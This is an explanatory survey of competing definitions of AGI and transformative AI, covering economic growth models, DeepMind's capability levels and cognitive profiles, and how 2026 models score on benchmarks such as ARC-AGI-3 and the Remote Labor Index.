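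Pascual Restrepo of Yale assumes a more capable technology. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as technology that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottlenecks, the tasks that would otherwise hold back growth. People may keep some of the other work because automating it isn't worth the computing power. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), Restrepo suggests that much of what people do today may not be needed for future growth and "may never be automated".

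Wages in this economy approach the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If $20,000 worth of computing could do a translator's work for a year, employers would have little reason to pay a translator much more. Total output becomes proportional to computing power plus human work, with human work measured by the computing power needed to reproduce it. If the economy has Q units of computing power and H units of human work, then:

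labour's share of income = H ÷ (Q + H)

When Q equals H, workers receive half of all income. When Q is 99 times as large as H, they receive 1%. Their share approaches zero as computing power grows, but their pay does not, because their work still produces as much as before. In their introduction to the volume's chapter on taxation, Agrawal and colleagues say it builds on Restrepo's demonstration that "labor income approaches zero", but his result concerns labour's *share* of income.

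Benjamin Jones and Restrepo both make conditional forecasts about bottlenecks, but they assume different levels of AI capability, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Jones considers a period when AI cannot yet do some research tasks, while Restrepo considers the long run, when it can do every valuable task. In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) commend him for defining AGI in economic terms. This definition makes his results precise, but they need not hold for AI geniuses that can think about a clinical trial without being able to run one.

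Other chapters fit a weaker technology. Manning and Aguirre count 7.2 million American workers who are highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. The count is useful if AI affects some desk jobs well before others, but nearly every desk job would be exposed if AI surpassed the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains.

A rise in productivity, the economists' test, can also be a poor guide to welfare. In one chapter, Athey and Morton study countries that import AI from a supplier with monopoly power. They find that AI can leave such a country worse off even when it raises productivity, because workers there lose jobs while the supplier takes much of the gain.

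### The July 2026 statement

The organisers returned to the historical comparison when they addressed a wider public. In December 2025, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) described transformative AI as technology that could bring economic change comparable to the Industrial Revolution, but far faster and broader in scope. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists all three economists among the volume's five editors.

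The following July they went further in a public statement, "We Must Act Now", which they organised with the economist Tom Cunningham (Forbes, 2026). It says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act immediately by studying "the economics of transformative AI" and creating institutions that steer AI towards complementing humans.

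More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed the warning when the organisers published it, and the number was approaching 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signatories included the economists Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who usually disagree about politics, the technologists Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt, and people with policymaking experience, such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo.

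Axios attributes this breadth to a "tight and vague" text. The organisers did not define transformative AI, although three of them had published a numerical threshold for it the year before. They also did not say how likely the transformation was or by what measure it would be larger than the Industrial Revolution, and they gave no example of a policy that would steer AI in the right direction.

This allowed people with very different expectations to sign. One signatory was Daron Acemoglu of MIT, whose published estimate of AI's economic effect is among the lowest. Korinek and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI adds 1.6% to GDP by 2030, which they note is only slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate. An economist can expect a small effect and still agree that AI *could* have an enormous one, so the signatures are poor evidence that economists expect a second industrial revolution.

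The loudest disagreement was about policy. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution accepted that AI might have big effects and bring risks, but he objected to telling policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that AI needs steering because the pursuit of AGI is in practice "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". A precise definition of transformative AI would not have settled this, because the two economists differ mainly over whether governments can improve on the direction companies choose.

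### Anthropic's economic scenarios

In September 2026, Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues took a more exact approach in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute. They point out that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and that many are hard to compare because they come from different analytical frameworks. Their model forecasts growth, wages and unemployment from assumptions about what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps. They present three scenarios for the US economy without assigning them probabilities.

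| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 30% of all work (50% × 60%). Cognitive occupations make up about 62% of employment, so this is almost half of all cognitive work. If the same AI spread only as far as in the modest scenario, people would use it for about 16% of cognitive work (50% × 20% ÷ 62%). A forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2030 is therefore not enough to predict its effects that year.

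The paper's title applies "transformative AI" to all three scenarios, but its abstract mentions "transformative effects" only for the extreme one. The modest scenario clearly falls short of the TFP definition, because growth is less than half a percentage point above normal. The substantial scenario is borderline. If capital earns about 40% of income, TFP growth reaches 3% only if the capital stock grows by no more than about 5.5% that year. In the extreme scenario, capital earns 55% of income, and TFP growth exceeds 5% unless capital grows by more than about 19%, assuming employment does not grow.

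These results depend heavily on how the model treats bottlenecks. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks complement each other, so the tasks AI cannot do limit the benefit of those it can. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics and some ways automated research could lead to further automation. As a result, the model cannot produce the explosive growth that Davidson considered, and they say its estimates of AI's effect on innovation are likely too low.

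They also asked 10,980 American adults for their own assumptions in August 2026. Entering the median answers into the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario, although the median respondent expected AI to be more capable than that scenario assumes and to replace workers less often. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on a task suited to it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time.

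## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and cognitive profiles

Economists would need years of data to tell whether AI had met their productivity threshold, but engineers want a measure they can apply to a system before anyone has used it. In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed one in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They included Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier. Their framework grades how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. The researchers hoped it would help discussions of AGI the way the standard levels of driving automation had helped discussions of self-driving cars. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2023) that the next time people tried to define AGI in policy,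 maybe "we can just point people to this".

### Six principles for a definition

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition of AGI should:

1. concern what a system can do, whatever process it uses;
2. measure both generality and performance;
3. require cognitive tasks, and "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks;
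4. count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it;
5. use realistic tasks that people value, even if these are hard to score automatically;
6. describe stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

Google DeepMind's framework considers only capabilities, so a system need not match the brain's complexity, as Gubrud's definition required, or have a mind, as in Searle's "strong AI". The framework requires performance as well as generality. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had called language models AGI because of their generality, but Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, does not yet perform well enough.

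Because the definition ignores deployment, it doesn't depend on laws or social attitudes. A system could meet it before anyone put the system to work, which is also true of Karnofsky's jobs condition.

### Performance and generality

Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Each level on Google DeepMind's scale has a narrow and a general version. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group.

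| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
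| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 to "Exceptional" in September 2025. "Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

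Morris and colleagues judged the best language models of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made the models Emerging AGI overall. The researchers called these placements approximate, and they are now out of date.

It is easy to apply the scale with the wrong comparison group. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but under their own scale they should have compared it with people who can draw. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, since many users could not write the prompts needed to get its best pictures.

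The DeepMind researchers also placed other people's definitions on the scale. They matched Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition with Emerging AGI, and Legg's, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, with Competent AGI. They matched OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with Virtuoso AGI. If these placements are right, people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived are often using different thresholds on the same scale.

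OpenAI's definition fits the levels less well than the others do, because it covers paid work, while the levels cover cognitive tasks, paid or unpaid. Its level also depends on which humans a system must outperform. The definition is close to Competent AGI if the system must outperform the typical worker, and it reaches Virtuoso only if the system must outperform nearly everyone.

### A separate scale for autonomy

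How much a system can do differs from how much people let it do alone, so Morris and colleagues use a second scale for autonomy:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with pencil and paper |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Translating a sign with an app |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents |
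| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training at chess with a program |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Advancing science by predicting protein structures |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that acts by itself |

Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people can still choose to give AI less. A school might ban AI from an exam, for example, no matter how capable it is. Morris and colleagues thought that full autonomy would probably require at least Virtuoso AGI, and they associated full autonomy with the risks of misaligned goals and concentrated power. At the Consultant level of autonomy, they were more concerned that people would trust AI too much.

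The highest autonomy level, Agent, includes the assumption that the system can act in line with people's wishes without continuous oversight and consult them when necessary. An unreliable program that a company leaves to run unattended therefore has no clear place on the scale, although a regulator might worry about that case most.

### Most tasks or every task?

Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" for AGI, to which testers would keep adding tasks, but they did not propose a test themselves. They left open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether any, such as learning new skills, should be required. Testers could show that a system falls short of a level by finding ordinary tasks it can't do, but no finite list of tests could prove that there are none.

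The missing share can be written as *q*. A system's general level is then the highest level L for which:

share of tasks on which the system reaches level L or better ≥ *q*

"Levels of AGI" (2023) is inconsistent about *q*, the share of tasks on which a system must reach the minimum performance. Its definition of the levels requires that performance on "most" tasks, which could mean just over half. Later it says the share would be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. It leaves the exact figure open rather than choosing one such as 90%.

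This number matters because AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that excel on difficult benchmarks but still fail at some basic tasks. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) treats a level of AGI as a "floor" of general ability, which a system's stronger abilities exceed. Taken literally, a floor requires *q* to be 100%, which is much stricter than "most tasks".

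A separate proposed measure, the "jaggedness index", shows how uneven a system's abilities are. For each task, testers subtract the human average from the system's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. They limit the result to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one extraordinary ability does not dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks.

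In the paper's example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 on mathematics and −1.02 on visual reasoning. Both scores are about 1.5 away from their average of 0.49, so the index is 1.50. The model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47, which gives an index of 0.91. The newer model scores higher on both tasks, and its scores are more even because its visual reasoning improved more.

The index also depends on which humans the model is compared with. The mathematics score compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with people who sat a selective contest, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, but the visual score uses the human average. If Gemini were compared with ordinary adults in mathematics, that score would probably reach the limit of 3, and the model's index would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0. A system that is equally bad at everything scores zero, so a low index is not a sign of ability.

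### Ten faculties in place of one grade

In March 2026 another DeepMind team, which again included Legg and Morris, published a framework that gives systems no overall grade. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten "faculties", or broad mental abilities, and compare a system with people on each. Eight are basic, while the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

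Testers would first give the system a wide range of tasks designed to isolate each faculty. They would keep the tasks private ("held out") so that no developer could train a model on the answers, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (finishing high school in the United States). The result would be a profile showing the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

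The table gives such a profile for an invented system:

| Faculty | What it covers | Invented percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Extracting information from images, sound and text | 93 |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | 97 |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | 91 |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills | 35 |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | 96 |
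| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | 98 |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | 30 |
| Executive functions | Planning, inhibition, switching between tasks | 92 |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular fields | 97 |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding well | 94 |

To apply the 2023 levels, suppose that each faculty supplies a tenth of the tasks, that the system performs equally well on all tasks within a faculty, and that the percentiles refer to skilled adults. The system then reaches the 90th percentile on 80% of tasks, but its level depends on a rule that nobody has fixed. If "most tasks" means more than half, the system is Expert AGI. If it means at least 90%, the system is two levels lower, at Emerging, because it reaches the 50th percentile required for Competent on only 80% of tasks. It is also Emerging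 if every faculty must reach the level, or if learning must.

The 2026 framework avoids this problem by reporting all ten numbers. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on one or more faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations. Here, the system is weak in learning and metacognition, so it might do excellent work on familiar problems but fail to learn a company's procedures or notice when it is guessing.

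The profile doesn't show whether the system is AGI. Burnell and colleagues say that a system lagging behind humans on any faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, which counts against this system. But they don't say what profile would qualify. They would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

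### From skilled adults to a broad sample

The 2023 levels compare a system with people who have the relevant skill. The 2026 profiles use a broad sample of people, many of whom may lack that skill, so the same percentile can be much easier to reach.

Suppose a fraction *s* of the sample can program, and every programmer does better on a coding test than everyone else. A system that outperforms a fraction *p* of the programmers then has this position in the whole sample:

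broad percentile = (1 − *s*) + (*s* × *p*)

If one person in five can program, a system as good as the median programmer is at the 90th percentile of the broad sample (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). If one in fifty can, it is at the 99th. On the 2023 scale, the system would be only Competent at programming in both cases.

The difference is small for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as understanding speech, but larger for specialised knowledge of law, medicine or coding, which Burnell and colleagues include under memory. Many of the invented system's high scores might therefore fall well short of Expert by the older standard.

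If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher, but most people would probably still fall below the median on at least one faculty and so have a significant cognitive weakness by the standard for AI systems. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on every faculty can match at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but few people would be above the median on all ten.

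### Uses and limits for engineers

A cognitive profile can help an engineer find out why a system fails. If an AI agent keeps abandoning long projects, a low score for executive functions would point to poor planning, while a low score for memory would suggest that it loses information. Repeating the same private tests on each new version would also show whether a fix worked and whether it made anything else worse. Percentiles are less useful for the strongest systems, because a system that outperforms everyone in the sample can't score higher when it improves.

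Burnell and colleagues profiled only hypothetical systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. Tests were most lacking for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these faculties.

Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a memory test, the test measures its searching rather than its memory. *A Definition of AGI*, which proposes the ten-part psychometric score, calls such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would nevertheless test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use, and they would give the human participants the same tools.

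They also acknowledge that the link between the faculties and practical performance needs more evidence, and that developers must still test a system on the work it will do. A drawback of the new approach is that tasks that isolate one faculty resemble ordinary work less, although they are better for diagnosis. The 2023 principles called for realistic tasks and included a warning that psychological tests designed for people might not be valid for machines.

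Reliability is another difficulty, because a system can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In November 2026, DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Its 544 prompts form 136 groups, each with one question and three variations, and cover skills such as counting objects and reading signs. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

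Small error rates compound when a task has many steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will get four in a row right about 92% of the time and fifty in a row about 36% of the time.

### Cost, adoption and harm

An economist would also need to know what a system costs. Neither framework includes cost, so two systems could have identical profiles even if one cost $2 per task and the other $200. Karnofsky's jobs condition, by contrast, required AI to cost roughly the same as human workers. Burnell and colleagues do recommend measuring speed, since a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

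Adoption depends on whether people can tell where a system will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes this point with an economic model in which a system can be very good on average but hard to use productively, because users can't easily tell where its errors are concentrated. It cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

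Researchers have begun to connect cognitive profiles with jobs. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated the abilities of six AI systems from 19,535 test items. They also asked 410 employees in six kinds of work which abilities their tasks required. Each employee imagined building a "robot helper" for a task and divided 100 points among its five most important abilities. The researchers then combined the two sets of results into a score for how well each system suits each task.

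Prunty and colleagues had to decide how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Suppose a task needs two abilities equally, and an uneven system scores 16 on one and 1 on the other, while an even system scores 5 on both. The uneven system is ahead on the ordinary average, by 8.5 to 5. If only the weaker ability counts, the even system is ahead by 5 to 1. Prunty and colleagues chose the geometric mean as a middle course, which puts the even system ahead by 5 to 4 (√(16 × 1) = 4).

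Their scores rank systems for a trial but do not give the probability that a system will succeed. They also found that different kinds of work drew on much the same core abilities. If so, a cognitive profile may reveal little about which jobs AI will affect first. Morris and colleagues (2026) likewise suggest that profiles of practical skills or actual use may be better than cognitive ones for questions about the labour market. They expect uneven systems to complement workers, who can do what the AI can't, while more even systems may have little effect until they become cheap enough to replace people quickly and on a large scale. They have not tested this hypothesis.

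A regulator would need to know what harm a system could do and how it tends to behave. Burnell and colleagues leave willingness to take risks and alignment with human values to separate tests. Two systems at the same level can also be dangerous in different ways, for example if one is unusually persuasive and the other unusually good at cyberattacks. Morris and colleagues think systems with an Emerging floor are less likely to have serious effects, whatever their strengths, but they warn that people who track only the floor could be surprised by a sudden rise in one ability. A law that applied only to Competent AGI and above could therefore exempt a system for being bad at learning new skills, even if it was exceptionally good at breaking into computers.

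## One generation of models judged by several definitions of AGI

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. Astra could score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, its work was as good as a human professional's only about 21% of the time, according to Anthropic. Someone who defines AGI by the ability to learn and someone who defines it by paid work could accept both results and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

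Judging the same models by several definitions helps separate disagreements about what the models can do from disagreements about what "AGI" means. No model has results for every relevant test, so this comparison combines results from several leading models of 2026, mainly Astra, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### The case that AGI has arrived

The best-developed argument that AGI already exists appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science, used a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They concluded that current language models have general intelligence if individual people do.

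They first rejected four requirements as unfair, Johnson explains in an account for their university, UC San Diego. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a brain, or surpass humans. No individual is perfect or good at everything, and a machine that surpassed everyone would be superintelligent, which is a different claim.

They then considered three tiers of evidence:

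- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

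Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. Most people never reach the second, yet nobody doubts their general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes the further argument that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and that the same method should apply to machines.

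They answer most objections by asking whether anyone would hold a human to the same standard. Models state falsehoods confidently, but so do people with false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess player who takes ten years to reach mastery is as good as one who takes a year. Models act only when prompted, but they argue that an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first.

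### Replies to Chen and colleagues

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that benchmark scores are poor evidence of generality, because a benchmark isolates a narrow skill and developers can train a model on similar questions. They argue that AGI requires reliable performance in unfamiliar situations and the pursuit of goals without constant human help, that this was the term's original meaning, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it. The history only partly supports that claim, since Goertzel and Pennachin's definition stressed solving new problems, but Gubrud's earlier one compared machines with the brain.

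Their best evidence is about how models reach an answer. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently withheld judgement, whereas models tended to give confident ratings. A test that checks only the final answers would miss this difference.

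Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But that is a forecast of AI's effect, and a capable system can have little effect if few people use it. They also discount AI's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the proofs mostly recombined existing techniques and some of the problems were obscure. AI solved much better-known problems later in 2026.

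The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. A large enough look-up table could contain a good reply to every possible typed conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be bigger than the visible universe, so it is no guide to how real models work, but it shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. Maudlin's comparison with fruit is more useful. Shoppers can recognise real fruit at a glance, but they would need to look more closely if they knew that skilled people had spent years making convincing fakes. Similarly, how engineers built a model matters when judging its intelligence from its answers, though the comparison doesn't establish how much.

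Language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, thinks this known mechanism explains their behaviour without any need to assume intelligence. On this view, AGI would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism could not fully explain. This is a demanding condition, because engineers know the basic mechanism of everything they build. It also seems to make intelligence depend on ignorance of how a system works, yet people would not become less intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

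Another commenter, Daniel Story, found an inconsistency in the definition. Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve moving a body, they call the requirement anthropocentric, even though any definition based on human abilities is already anthropocentric. They could exclude physical tasks, as Google DeepMind does, but they would have to say so in the definition.

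### A score for ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote with 32 others in October 2025, states its requirements in much more detail. The 32 included Gary Marcus, who later helped write the reply to Chen and colleagues. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. A total score of 100% counts as AGI.

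| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
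| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, such as the name of someone the user introduced yesterday or the plot of a film from last weekend. They also got none of the four points in the retrieval score for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts). A model that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90% and still not count as AGI.

The website for *A Definition of AGI* lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models of late 2026 have no published scores under its definition. But anyone can do the assessment by hand, and a score for Astra would be informative. Assessors would first have to decide whether a model that saves notes in a file and reads them back the next day is storing memories or working around its inability to store them.

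A low score also doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence. David Duffy, another Daily Nous commenter, compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which can prevent someone from forming new memories. Such a person would lose many of the memory points, but Duffy would still call them generally intelligent. Hawking would have lost points for speed, which covers reaction times and moving a pointer. The score measures how closely a system matches a typical educated adult, while Chen and colleagues ask which of that adult's abilities are necessary for intelligence.

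### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet emphasizes how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the chess example, Chen and colleagues consider the two masters equally good and treat the extra nine years as irrelevant to intelligence, but under Chollet's definition those years count against the slower learner.

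The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of one pattern of coloured squares turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new pattern. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, uses turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, discover how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that the leading models scored under 1% at launch.

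Scores then rose quickly, partly because of changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when the settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense the older parts of a long session. No leading model had got past the game's first level with the official harness.

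Astra's result in September also depended on the harness. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its reasoning. Testing with the second harness cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the software too much credit. As ARC Prize describes it, the harness only preserves and condenses Astra's own work, and a human player also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. But the 37-point gap shows how much Astra depends on outside help with memory, the ability on which GPT-5 had scored zero.

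*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the more helpful harness by December. In ARC Prize's competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before.

Even a perfect score doesn't show that a system meets Chollet's definition, which covers *any* skill a human can acquire. The winning competition entries are open-source programs that people can run offline, and their success at coloured-square puzzles doesn't show that they could learn a skill such as bookkeeping. ARC Prize says its benchmarks measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, and it makes new ones as models improve.

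"Efficiently" also has several meanings. Astra uses few actions per game, but it trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* treats the cost of each task as another measure of efficiency. A model can therefore use fewer actions than people but need more training data or cost more per task.

### Paid work and expert mathematics

OpenAI's definition requires systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The Remote Labor Index is one of the closest available tests, because it uses projects that clients paid for and measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the rate it reported for Astra.

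That is a large improvement in 13 months, but the index doesn't measure most economically valuable work. Remote freelance projects are a small and unusual part of the economy. They leave out physical work, and much of what employees do, such as training a colleague or noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing, is hard to package as a project. The index also counts work that is as good as a human's, while OpenAI's definition requires AI to do better.

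Cognitive occupations make up about 62% of American employment, according to the figure Korinek and colleagues use. As a rough calculation, if the projects represented all cognitive work perfectly and AI could do no physical work, a score of 41.3% would correspond to about 26% of all work (0.413 × 0.62). An agent would need to score about 81% to cover half of all work. The required score would be lower if work were weighted by pay, since cognitive jobs usually pay more.

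Other evidence also suggests that the models fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out. *The Economics of p(doom)* acknowledged in April 2026 that prominent writers thought AGI had arrived, but added that its transformative economic effects were yet to come.

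The models look much stronger in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture says that if a network stays connected when any single link breaks, a collection of loops can cover every link exactly twice. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared the same month. These results put AI at something like the superhuman tier in mathematics, which Chen and colleagues considered unnecessary for AGI.

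These results show great depth in one field, but not breadth. Sol, for example, could prove a famous conjecture but scored poorly on puzzle games under the standard settings. Some claims that AGI has arrived also rest on a single field. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, speculated that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, and noted that Claude codes about as well as the company's best engineers.

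### One claim under six families of definition

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The wording was Aguilera Briones's reconstruction of an argument common between 2023 and 2025.

Aguilera Briones collected definitions that were precise enough to show what they measured, and sorted them into families by what each counts as an achievement. The next step was to rate one example from each family as low, partial or high on five criteria:

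1. whether competent people could agree on the result of a test;
2. whether the definition requires breadth;
3. whether it is explicit about autonomy;
4. whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with;
5. whether results stay comparable over time.

There was no total score because a total would hide the differences. A separate audit recorded who wrote each definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, and who can certify or revise it. A sixth family rejects the idea of a single measure, so most of the criteria did not apply to it.

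The claim then received these verdicts, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025:

| Family | What counts as an achievement | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Outperforming people on chosen tasks | Can be true, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Doing people's paid work | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Levels of capability | A position on DeepMind's scale | Only "Emerging" AGI |
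| Psychometric | Matching an educated adult across all abilities | Not AGI |
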